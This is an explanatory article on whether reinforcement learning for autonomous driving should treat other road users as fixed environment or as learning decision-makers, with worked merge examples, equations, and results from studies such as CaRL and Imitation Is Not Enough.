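# Other Road Users as Environment or as Decision-Makers in Reinforcement Learning for Driving

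## What it means to treat other drivers as environment or as decision-makers

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward actions that brought higher rewards. In driving, training adjusts the policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what a driver observes into an action such as braking or steering. An untrained policy acts mostly at random and crashes often, so nearly all the practice happens in simulation. The simulation needs other traffic and a way to control it.

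The ego vehicle is the car whose policy is being trained or tested. Designers can treat the other cars as part of its environment, like the kerb and the traffic lights, or as decision-makers with their own aims, who respond to the ego vehicle and may anticipate it or learn alongside it. The two treatments are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions, but designers can easily keep relying on that equivalence after the conditions no longer hold.

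### A merge, modelled three ways

Suppose the ego vehicle comes down a ramp toward a busy road while a car in the nearest lane arrives at about the same moment. The ego vehicle can go, pulling in ahead of the car, or wait and pull in behind it. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (2020) starts from the merging driver's uncertainty about which to do. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (2020) describes the choice of the driver on the main road as yielding or blocking (closing the gap). Let the reward for going be 1 if the other driver yields and −10 if the other driver blocks, since the two then crash. The reward for waiting is 0.

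The simplest model of the ego vehicle's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" marks the assumption that the present state and the action settle the odds of what comes next, so that the history adds nothing. There is one learner. It looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, and the best achievable value V* of each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

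$$V^*(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

Many reinforcement learning algorithms work by estimating V*, or a close relative of it, from experience.

*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a very simple driving MDP. The ego vehicle crosses an intersection without traffic lights, choosing one of nine accelerations every quarter of a second, while four other cars hold a constant speed. The positions and velocities of those cars therefore determine where they will be next, and the transition function is deterministic.

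The merge needs some randomness. If drivers on the main road yield with a fixed probability q, going is worth

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-10) = 11q - 10$$

and this beats waiting only when q exceeds 10/11, about 91%. Against drivers who yield 95% of the time, going earns 0.45 per attempt on average. Against drivers who yield 90% of the time it loses 0.10.

The −10 is in the range that researchers use. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used a penalty of 10 for a collision and a reward of at most 1 per time step. It is still a poor guide to real merging, because a driver who accepted a one-in-eleven chance of crashing at every ramp would soon crash. With a crash penalty of c, the policy goes only when the probability of avoiding a crash is above c/(1+c), so a policy that goes only when the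 risk is below one in a million needs a penalty of about a million. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made the general point that the penalty must be much larger than one over the accident probability, and that penalties that size make the learning signal extremely noisy.

A single rate q also averages over drivers who nearly always let people in and drivers who never do, and the ego vehicle cannot see which kind it has met. When part of the state is hidden, the model becomes a partially observable MDP. The learner gets observations that depend on the hidden state, and it can keep a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

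Suppose half the drivers always yield and half never do. Going without watching first is then worth −4.5. Now suppose that at any moment 85% of yielders ease off the accelerator and 15% of the others do. Seeing a driver ease off once raises the belief that the driver will yield from 50% to 85%, which is still below the threshold for going. A second, independent sign raises it to 97%, and going becomes worth about 0.67. So under partial observation, watching for a moment can be valuable even though it earns no reward. The percentages come from a two-room sensor example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work on how game theory and reinforcement learning correspond.

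In practice, researchers often leave out the belief state. Hoel and colleagues trained a truck to drive among 25 cars on a simulated three-lane highway. They say in a footnote that the problem is strictly a partially observed MDP, because the truck cannot observe the internal state of the other cars' driver models. They treated it as an ordinary MDP, using only the latest positions and speeds, and found this was enough for their purpose.

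Unlike the previous two models, a Markov game gives the other driver a reward. Several agents choose their actions simultaneously, the transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) depends on all of those actions, and each agent i has its own reward Rᵢ. With only one agent, the game reduces to an MDP. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the natural extension of the MDP to a road full of learning cars. Because no car's sensors cover the whole scene, driving papers usually add a private observation for each agent, as *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palanisamy, 2019) proposed.

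Partial observability is harder to handle with two drivers than with one. A single learner can summarize its history as a belief about the world. Garrido-Merchán explains that with two drivers, the ego vehicle must also predict the other driver's next action, which depends on things only the other driver has seen.

### When the game collapses into a one-agent problem

Suppose every other driver j follows a fixed policy πⱼ(aⱼ | s), a set of probabilities for each action in each state. Garrido-Merchán proves that agent i then faces an ordinary MDP, whose transition function is

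$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. In words: take each combination of things the others might do, weight it by how likely their policies make it, and add up the resulting odds for the next state. The reward averages in the same way. At the merge the sum has two terms, one for yielding and one for not yielding, and what comes out is the expression 11q − 10. The other driver has vanished from the notation and left behind a number. The optimal policy in the reduced problem is exactly what game theorists call a best response to those particular drivers.

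The other cars need not be passive in this formulation. Their policies πⱼ depend on the state, which includes the ego vehicle's position and speed. For example, a driver who brakes hard whenever another car edges over the line is following a fixed policy, and the ego vehicle can learn to exploit that policy within an MDP.

Other drivers' memory complicates the MDP, but the problem is manageable. For example, a driver who has already let two cars in may have run out of patience by the third. If that driver's memory takes finitely many values, adding it to the state restores the MDP, but if the ego vehicle cannot observe it, the result is a partially observed MDP. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw a harder problem, arguing that the behaviour of other road users need not be Markov in any state a car could build, and that partially observed MDPs and games could both yield impractical algorithms.

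They avoided this problem by using policy gradients, a family of methods that directly adjust the policy to favor actions that preceded high reward. The family includes PPO, the algorithm used in most driving studies. They showed that the basic estimate of how to adjust the policy is correct on average without any Markov assumption. However, many practical variants add a learned value function to the estimate, and the usual form of that function brings the assumption back. The result also applies only to the traffic as it is at the moment of the update.

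If the other drivers are learning, the probabilities πⱼ in the sum above change with each update. T and R for the ego vehicle change with them, so the solution of the Bellman equation moves while the algorithm is still approaching it. According to Garrido-Merchán, the MDP assumption then fails, and the standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning (a classic algorithm that estimates the value of each action) no longer applies. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the ego vehicle's behaviour affects what the other drivers learn. For example, a car that always goes teaches drivers on the main road to yield. An MDP built by averaging over today's drivers cannot represent this effect.

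### The same payoffs as a game

So far q has been a fact about the world that one could measure by watching drivers at a ramp. If the driver on the main road has the same payoffs, q becomes an outcome of the two drivers' choices. Each driver now gets 1 for going while the other gives way, 0 for giving way, and −10 if both go.

| | Main-road driver goes | Main-road driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
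| Ramp driver goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Ramp driver waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

(The ramp driver's payoff comes first.) This is a version of the game of chicken. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither driver gains by changing alone, and this game has three. In one, the ramp driver goes and the main-road driver gives way. In another, they do the reverse. Each of these two is a convention that works because both drivers share it, and a driver who departs from it alone loses either 1 or 10.

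The remaining equilibrium is mixed. If the other driver goes with probability p, the expected payoff of going is (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, which equals the payoff of waiting at p = 1/11. When both drivers go with probability 1/11, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Each then gives way 10/11 of the time, which is the 91% threshold at which the ego vehicle is indifferent between going and waiting. This equilibrium works badly on the road, since both drivers wait in about 83% of encounters, one goes in about 17%, and they crash in just under 1%, for an average payoff of zero each. It is also fragile, because if one driver becomes slightly more willing to go, the other's best reply is to always wait.

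These figures depend heavily on the reward. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave simulated cars a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for a collision. With those values in this one-shot merge, going has a higher expected reward than yielding when the other driver yields more than 43% of the time, and in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes 57% of the time. These percentages don't predict how the cars in the paper drove, because those cars had a longer task in which a crash had other consequences. They do show how much one constant in the reward can affect a simulated driver's behavior.

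Having several equilibria matters more in driving than in chess or Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the same value, and a player trained toward one can safely meet an opponent trained toward another. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) observes that most successes of self-play, in which copies of the policy in training also control other agents, come from variants of such games, and that driving probably isn't one. At the merge, a ramp driver trained under the convention that ramps go first will crash with a main-road driver trained under the convention that the main road goes first, even though each policy is optimal against the partners it trained with.

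A single network controlling both cars can still settle on a convention, because its input includes whether the car is on the ramp or the main road. Without that information, both cars would have to have the same probability of going, and 1/11 would be the only equilibrium left.

### Reacting, planning and learning

"Reactive", "interactive" and "intelligent" traffic can mean different things. It helps to ask separately whether the other cars react to the ego vehicle, whether they plan based on what they expect it to do, and whether they learn from experience.

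| Who controls the other cars | Reacts to the ego vehicle | Plans in view of what it will do | Learns from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | No | No | No |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Yes, when following it | No | No |
| Self-play copies | Yes | Not explicitly | During training |
| Human drivers | Yes | Yes | Yes, over many trips |

In log replay, the other cars repeat movements recorded on a real road, whatever the ego vehicle does. *DriveMLP* (2026) chooses log replay deliberately, because its reward measures how far the ego vehicle strays from the recorded human driver's path, and that path is a sensible target only if everyone else moves as they did in the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports many collisions under log replay once the ego vehicle departs from the recording, and far fewer when learned models control the traffic. At the merge, a main-road car that did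 not slow in the recording will drive through an ego vehicle that pulls out, while one that did slow will brake even if the ego vehicle stays on the ramp.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. *Driving is a Game* (2025) calls IDM reactive and log replay non-reactive, but IDM is reactive only in a narrow sense. It controls only speed along a lane, and it takes a merging car into account only once the simulator counts that car as the car ahead, so an IDM car doesn't slow down early to let another car in. At one junction that *nuPlan-R* (2025) uses as an illustration, the IDM car always forces its way through, while a car controlled by a learned traffic model yields.

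Such learned models are networks trained on recorded human driving and then used to control the traffic. They react more flexibly than IDM, but they don't learn after training, so for the ego vehicle they are as fixed as IDM's formula.

Self-play copies react using the same network that drives the ego vehicle, and they change whenever that network changes. Whether they plan depends on what counts as planning. A typical driving network goes from observation to action in one pass, without explicitly forecasting what the ego vehicle will do, though it can learn to behave as if it had. Human drivers react, change and plan. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes highway merging as a negotiation between the entering driver and those already on the road, which makes little sense unless each side is thinking about the other.

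Of the three properties, reacting never breaks the reduction to one agent, learning does, and planning sometimes does. A driver who plans by extrapolating the ego vehicle's path from its current speed and then picking a reply is applying a fixed rule to the state, which an MDP can include in its transition dynamics. But if a driver knows how the ego vehicle's policy works, their best reply changes every time training changes that policy. No fixed πⱼ describes such a driver, even if they never learn from experience.

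### What the traffic does and what the algorithm represents

Designers have to choose what the other cars do during training and what the learning algorithm represents about them. These two decisions are easy to mistake for one.

A project can train many cars together while using an algorithm designed for a single agent. Wang and colleagues trained by self-play, with every car running the current policy. Their algorithm was independent PPO, which applies a standard single-agent update to each car's experience, using only that car's observations and rewards. They describe it as modelling the other agents as "part of a non-stationary environment". *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* likewise has up to 64 cars share one policy, with each action drawn from that car's own view of the scene. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes this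 shortcut as one in which the learner treats the other agents as one more source of unmodelled noise.

*DriveZero* (2026) contains something close to a controlled comparison. One version of its policy controls only the ego vehicle, among cars that run on log replay or IDM. Another version also controls up to ten of the surrounding cars. Both use the same simulator and PPO objective, and their average scores were comparable. The versions differ only in whether the traffic is fixed or learning, and the algorithm represents no more about other drivers in the second version than in the first.

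The ego vehicle can also model other drivers in more detail while the traffic stays fixed. In the ramp example, the population of drivers never changed, but the ego vehicle still calculated a belief about which kind of driver it was facing. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms by how fully they account for other agents. The least sophisticated ignore them. Others forget old experience quickly to keep up with change, prepare responses to a set of target opponents, or learn a model of each opponent. The most sophisticated assume that the opponent is also modelling them.

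A centralised critic combines learning traffic with explicit representation of other drivers. The critic is a second network that estimates how well the driving is going and guides the policy's updates. During training, engineers can feed it every car's action as well as the ego vehicle's own view. The other cars' choices then no longer act as noise in its estimates, and its target stays fixed for any given set of policies. Zhang and colleagues treat this arrangement, in which the cars pool information during training and then each drive on their own observations, as one of the two main schemes for multi-agent driving, alongside the fully independent one.

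### Non-stationarity in training and change on the road

Non-stationarity means that the world's response to the same action changes over time, here because other road users change their policies. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the standard example of two programs learning to play rock-paper-scissors. One comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first switches to rock, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

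If two learners at a merge both start by waiting, each finds that the other always gives way, so both switch to going. Each then faces a driver who never gives way, so both switch back to waiting. If they update in turn instead of together, the switching stops at once. The first to update starts going, the other's best reply is to keep waiting, and they settle into that convention. Which convention they reach depends on who updates first. Small update steps, such as PPO's, reduce the swings, but the outcome still depends on where learning began.

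Things other than drivers can also change. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that single-agent research calls an environment "non-stationary" when the environment itself changes during learning, and that models of such environments often assume a few possible modes with rare switches between them. Such a model might fit new speed limits, but it does not fit a road full of learners, because every combination of their policies is a separate mode and the switching never stops.

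Changes during training stop affecting the policy once engineers freeze it and put it in a car, but even a policy that trained stably can fail after deployment. Suppose an ego vehicle trains against fixed traffic that yields 95% of the time. Its problem is a true MDP, and it correctly learns to merge, earning 0.45 per merge. If drivers on the real road later yield only 85% of the time, the frozen policy keeps merging and loses 0.65 per merge. A policy from self-play may instead have trained unstably and then meet drivers whose habits never change. It can still crash if it learned that cars on the ramp go first and those drivers expect the main road to go first.

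## The case for treating other road users as part of the environment

Researchers who train a driving policy in fixed traffic think the ego vehicle should be the only thing in the simulation that learns. They can still accept that other drivers have goals and react to what happens around them. If the other drivers' policies don't change during training, those policies can be included in the transition function, and all the methods of single-agent reinforcement learning apply.

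### One learner and a stable target

When other road users' behavior does not change during training, the best achievable value of each state stays the same, so more training tends to bring the policy closer to a fixed target. If the score falls, the cause is the algorithm, the reward or chance, and engineers can look for it there.

Fixed traffic also makes it easier to see why a score rose. If a policy's success rate at the ramp goes from 80% to 90% in fixed traffic, the policy got better at merging with those drivers. In self-play, the same increase may have come from cars on the main road becoming more likely to yield, with the ego vehicle driving no better than before.

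Fixed traffic makes experiments repeatable too. Xie and Liu kept all the surrounding cars at a constant speed, so they could use a search program with full knowledge of the simulator to compute a near-optimal drive from each of 4,500 starting positions. None of those drives ended in a collision, which showed that every starting position had a safe way through. They then trained four algorithms with five random seeds each, and measured how far each fell short of the computed drives on the same 4,000 test positions. If the surrounding cars had been learning, their behavior would have depended on the algorithm being trained, and no single set of reference drives would have worked for all four.

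The last reason is that one encounter barely changes a driver's habits. In the few seconds a merge takes, a driver may brake, speed up or lose patience, but the habits behind those reactions took years to form. The argument assumes only that drivers are consistent, which is a much weaker assumption than that they are passive, because a fixed policy can still react to everything the ego vehicle does.

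All of this depends on four assumptions. Simulated drivers must respond as real ones would, including to manoeuvres that human drivers rarely attempt but a half-trained policy attempts constantly. Real drivers must respond to what the ego vehicle does, not to knowledge of how its policy works. Anything the ego vehicle cannot observe must either matter little or become apparent early enough for it to respond. Drivers' habits must also stay roughly the same once many cars run the policy. Keeping the simulated drivers' policies fixed during training makes the learning problem well defined, but does not make these assumptions true.

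### Replaying recordings

Designers get fixed traffic from three places: recordings, formulas, and models learned from recordings.

Log replay is simple, and its movements are human by construction. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, chose it for that reason. The project, led from the robotaxi company Waymo, was an early attempt to combine reinforcement learning with human driving data on a large scale. It used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second pieces. The method, BC-SAC, maximizes

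$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the usual expected reward, which here contains only penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. The second term, weighted by λ, is larger when the policy gives high probability to the actions that human drivers took in the recordings D. This second term makes the driving more natural. It also helps keep the simulation realistic, because the replayed cars' movements make sense only while the ego vehicle stays near the recorded driver's path.

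On the hardest 1% of scenes, BC-SAC crashed or left the road in 2.6% of runs, compared with 4.2% for the better of two pure imitation methods and 4.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Over all scenes, however, the better imitation method failed slightly less often than BC-SAC (2.5% against 2.8%) and made more progress along its route.

Many of the remaining failures came from the replay. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by cause and found that in 15 of BC-SAC's 40, a replayed car had driven into an ego vehicle that was no longer where the recorded driver had been. The same was true of 6 of the imitation method's 40. BC-SAC departed more from the recordings, partly for safety, so a larger share of its sampled failures occurred because other cars could not react. Lu and colleagues named reactive traffic as a promising next step.

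### The Intelligent Driver Model

A formula fixes the most obvious problem with replay, since a car that follows it will brake for the ego vehicle. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, devised IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration to

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\Big[1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\Big], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

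Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which it is closing that gap. The constants are the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b, the gap s₀ the driver keeps at a standstill, the time headway T the driver prefers when moving, and an exponent δ, usually 4. The gap the driver currently wants is s*. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the car accelerates gently to its desired speed. When the actual gap is much smaller than s*, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

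Suppose an IDM car is travelling at 15 m/s and would like to do 20. The ego vehicle cuts in 30 m ahead at 10 m/s, so the closing speed is 5 m/s. Let a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and δ = 4. The desired gap is

$$s^* = 2 + 15\times 1.5 + \frac{15\times 5}{2\sqrt{1.5\times 2}} \approx 2 + 22.5 + 21.7 = 46.2 \text{ m}$$

and the acceleration is

$$1.5\left[1-\left(\tfrac{15}{20}\right)^4-\left(\tfrac{46.2}{30}\right)^2\right] \approx 1.5\,[1-0.32-2.37] \approx -2.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

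The IDM car brakes at about 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. A moment earlier, on a clear road, it was accelerating at 1.0 m/s². If the ego vehicle held its speed, avoiding a collision would take only about 0.4 m/s² of braking. The formula gives about six times that because it also restores the driver's preferred distance. If the ego vehicle had merged at 15 m/s, the IDM car would have done almost nothing.

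Treiber and colleagues designed the model to be free of collisions. When a situation calls for more than comfortable braking, the simulated driver brakes harder than physics requires, to bring the situation back under control. The model also has no reaction time. These properties are useful for studying jams, where a simulated pile-up would ruin the experiment. But the model covers a single lane, and they deliberately left out anything that depends on changing lanes. Using it to rehearse cut-ins goes well beyond what it was designed for.

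Simulators often add a lane-changing rule called MOBIL. Under MOBIL, a car moves over when its own gain in acceleration, plus a "politeness factor" times the gains and losses of its neighbours, exceeds a threshold. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines MOBIL with a car-following model and argues that together they capture realistic interaction, since the cars keep sensible headways and weigh their own benefit against that of others. This is plausible for steady highway traffic, but less so where drivers negotiate.

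### How a policy comes to rely on other cars' brakes

In the cut-in example, IDM brakes much harder if the gap is smaller. At 20 m it brakes at about 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop. At 10 m the formula gives a deceleration beyond what any road car can achieve, so simulators usually cap it. If the ego vehicle merges at 10 m/s with a 10 m gap and then accelerates at 1 m/s², the other car would hit it in under three seconds if it kept its speed. The IDM car brakes at once and, with a cap of 8 m/s², matches the ego vehicle's speed in about 0.6 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by less than 2 m.

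During training, every one of these merges ends well. The ego vehicle reaches its destination sooner than it would by waiting, so the merges earn high reward and the policy shifts toward them. The reward does not reflect that each merge was safe only because the other car reacted. The policy has correctly learned the best response to drivers who always pay attention, so it will crash when it merges in front of one who is looking away.

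In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026) trained a policy for about 3,000 short episodes to cross an intersection among IDM cars. It learned to accelerate through at the highest available speed, and the IDM cars sometimes adjusted in time to avoid it. It got across in 47% of test episodes when it chose an action once a second, and in 55% when it chose five times a second. Gujgiczer and Szabó attribute the improvement to the IDM cars, which could adjust their speed more precisely at the higher rate.

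They then put the policy in control of all four cars at an intersection, and the success rate fell to 12%. That figure exaggerates how much worse the cars did, because one collision among the four makes the whole episode a failure. The share of cars that reached their destination fell from 55% to about 46%, and the amount of traffic also differed. The experiment is better evidence that the policy drove recklessly than that IDM cars had been preventing its collisions by braking.

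Designers can discourage this reliance without training the other vehicles. Hoel and colleagues penalized their truck 10 points, the same as for a collision, whenever it forced another vehicle to brake harder than 4.5 m/s². For the IDM car in the example, that penalty would apply at gaps below about 24 m. Designers can also include some drivers who behave badly. *DriveZero* makes a few cars ahead of the ego vehicle brake to a stop without warning, and *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests its policy among cars that hold their speed whatever happens, as a distracted driver might. Both measures work only against bad habits that designers anticipated.

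### Models learned from recordings

A traffic model trained on human driving needs no such list, at least in principle, because its reactions come from data. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses one called SMART, which works much like a language model. It has a vocabulary of half-second movements and repeatedly predicts the next one for every car in the scene. Its predictions depend on where all the cars are, including the ego vehicle, so a SMART car can slow down early to let another car in if drivers in the recordings did so in similar places.

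SMART has weaknesses that IDM lacks. It completes each half-second movement before predicting the next, so it can react to a sudden swerve up to half a second late. The recordings contain mostly competent driving, so they include few examples of how people respond to a car that behaves like an untrained policy. SMART therefore has to extrapolate early in training, when the ego vehicle behaves most strangely. IDM also extrapolates, but it uses a rule that anyone can inspect.

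SMART also shares a risk with IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that a policy trained against any single traffic model may learn that model's regularities instead of how to drive.

### Drivers of a hidden type

An obvious complaint about fixed traffic is that real drivers differ. But a one-agent model can include as many kinds of driver as its designers like. Give each driver a type z, drawn at random when the encounter begins and constant until it ends. The type might be "courteous" or "aggressive", or it might be a full set of IDM constants. The driver acts according to a fixed policy πⱼ(aⱼ | s, z). This is the partially observed MDP of the earlier merge example, with any number of types. After each action by the other driver, the ego vehicle's belief b about the type changes to b′:

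$$b'(z) \propto b(z)\,\pi_j(a_j\mid s,z)$$

A type becomes more probable in proportion to how well it predicted what the driver just did.

The cars around Hoel and colleagues' truck had hidden types of this sort: the truck could not observe their desired speeds, which were drawn at random between 15 and 35 m/s. Suppose the cars followed IDM with the constants above, and two of them were following slower traffic at a steady 15 m/s. One driver wants to go 30 m/s and keeps the usual headway of 1.5 seconds, while the other wants to go 20 m/s and keeps a shorter headway of about 1.26 seconds. Both settle about 25 m behind the car ahead, so the truck cannot tell them apart from a single snapshot. When the road clears, the first accelerates at 1.4 m/s² and the second at 1.0 m/s². A truck that remembers this difference can better predict which car will soon be alongside it, even if both later end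 up in a queue again.

This approach doesn't require game theory, because a driver's type is a property of the driver that the ego vehicle can infer from behavior. Like any model with fixed traffic, it fails for drivers who reason about the ego vehicle's policy, because training keeps changing that policy and therefore how those drivers behave.

Computing exact beliefs about 25 cars, each with several hidden constants, would be impractical. Researchers commonly give the network a few past observations or some form of memory instead, and hope it learns to extract the relevant information.

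### A gradient that does not need the Markov assumption

The policy-gradient result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues goes further, since it does not require the traffic to have any Markov state, hidden or otherwise. Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network, and let the ego vehicle drive for H steps, collecting a total reward R. The basic policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction

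$$\hat{\nabla} = R\,\sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Each term in the sum points toward weights that would have made the chosen action more likely. Multiplying by R makes the step large and positive after a good drive, and small or negative after a bad one. Their theorem is that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that averaged over many drives, it equals the true gradient of the expected reward. The proof requires no assumption about how the next state depends on the past.

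The proof is short. The probability of a whole drive is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$P_\theta = \prod_{t=1}^{H} P(s_t \mid \text{everything before } t)\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first kind of factor describes how the world, including all the other drivers, responds to the history so far. The second describes what the ego vehicle does. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ leaves only the policy's terms, because the world's response to a given history does not depend on the network's weights.

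For example, suppose a driver on the main road yields only to cars that signalled three seconds ago, and the ego vehicle's observations do not include its own past signals. No Markov model built from those observations can explain why some attempts to join the road succeed. The gradient update still makes signalling more likely, because drives that included a signal earned more reward on average.

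For fixed traffic this is a strong result, because the update still points in the right direction on average even if drivers' behavior depends on long memories or moods. Any single update may be far off, though, and the noise grows with the length of the drive, which was about 250 steps in their merging task. Subtracting a baseline from R can reduce the noise, and the theorem still holds as long as the baseline does not depend on the current action or anything after it. PPO usually adds a learned value function, which brings back the Markov assumption.

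The proof's guarantee no longer holds if other drivers adapt to the ego vehicle's policy, because the first kind of factor then depends on θ and the estimate leaves out part of the gradient.

In the ramp example, going is worth 11q − 10 if a fraction q of drivers yield. Suppose the ego vehicle goes with probability θ and main-road drivers gradually get used to it, so that q settles at 0.85 + 0.1θ. At θ = 0.5, 90% of drivers yield. The estimate treats that 90% as fixed and gives a gradient of 11 × 0.9 − 10 = −0.1, so the policy shifts toward waiting. Including the drivers' adaptation changes the gradient to +0.45, which favors going. A policy that starts at 0.5 and follows the estimate ends up always waiting and receives a reward of 0. If it had always gone, 95% of drivers would eventually have yielded, and it would have received a reward of 0.45 per merge.

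Each update can be unbiased for the traffic that produced it, yet the sequence of updates may converge to a poor policy or not converge at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limited this problem in their demonstration by splitting the simulated cars into two groups and holding one fixed while the other learned. When learning converged, they swapped the roles, and they did this for ten rounds. The theorem applies within each round, while the traffic is fixed, but does not guarantee that the rounds converge.

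### CaRL

The best recent result with fixed traffic comes from *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which uses PPO to train a small policy network with 2 million parameters. The network receives a top-down view of the road, with the exact positions and speeds of nearby road users supplied by the simulator, and outputs steering and acceleration. *CaRL* trains one version in CARLA, a 3D simulator of invented towns, and another in nuPlan, which starts 15-second scenes from recordings of real traffic.

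In nuPlan, each training episode used log replay or IDM with equal probability. Even in the IDM episodes, only the cars reacted, while pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements. The CARLA version drove at up to 80 km/h among the simulator's own traffic and through seven types of scripted emergency, such as another car running a red light.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - C_t$$

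where RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 when the car drives properly and smaller when it doesn't. Speeding lowers its factor steadily from 1 to 0 as the excess rises to 8 km/h, an imminent collision halves the reward, and driving on the wrong side of the road cancels it. For instance, a step that covers 0.1% of the route at 4 km/h over the limit earns 0.05 instead of 0.1. A collision or a red-light violation costs one point (the C in the formula) and ends the episode. The lost point matters much less than the lost future, since the car can earn nothing more from the rest of the route.

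Earlier projects mostly added up many separate rewards, for speed, position, heading and so on. Roach, a well-known example in CARLA, rewarded the car for matching the right speed at every moment, including a speed of zero at a red light. Some of its policies learned to sit through green lights so as to collect the reward for waiting at the next red. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at two mini-batch sizes (the number of samples behind each update), using CARLA's driving score, which runs to 100 and combines route completion with penalties for infractions:

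| | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's reward | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's reward | 21 | 38 |

Each number averages five training runs. Supporters of fixed traffic have this kind of experiment in mind. The simple reward does worse with the smaller mini-batch but better with the larger one. Because the other cars follow the same rules in all four cells, this reversal must come from the learner's reward and settings. If the other cars had also been learning, they would have been trained differently in each cell.

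Large mini-batches allowed many simulators to run in parallel, so training could use more samples. Going from 10 million to 300 million samples, which took a week on one machine with eight GPUs, raised the CARLA score from 31 to 64. On the same benchmark, Roach scored 22 and the best imitation method scored 62. A rule-based planner scored higher, at 73, but it was given advance information about which scripted emergency was coming.

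The nuPlan version trained on 500 million samples. Its results on a standard set of 1,118 scenes, again out of 100, were:

| Planner | Others on log replay | Others on IDM |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, tuned to the benchmark | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| The recorded human's own path | 93.5 | 80.3 |

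The tuned version used a billion samples and a reward modelled on the benchmark's scoring formula. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. The bottom row shows how much the traffic model matters. The path that a human drove safely scores only 80 when IDM controls the other cars, because they are no longer where they were during the original drive. CaRL loses less than a point between the columns, while the imitation planner loses seven. However, CaRL had trained in both kinds of traffic, so its small loss is only weak evidence of how it would perform in a third kind.

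CaRL's network receives other cars' current speeds but no other information about their past behavior, and the team found that it did not need any on either benchmark. This might mean that hidden driver types matter little in driving. But the simulated cars follow fixed paths or a formula, so it could equally mean that their past behavior would reveal little that the network needs to know.

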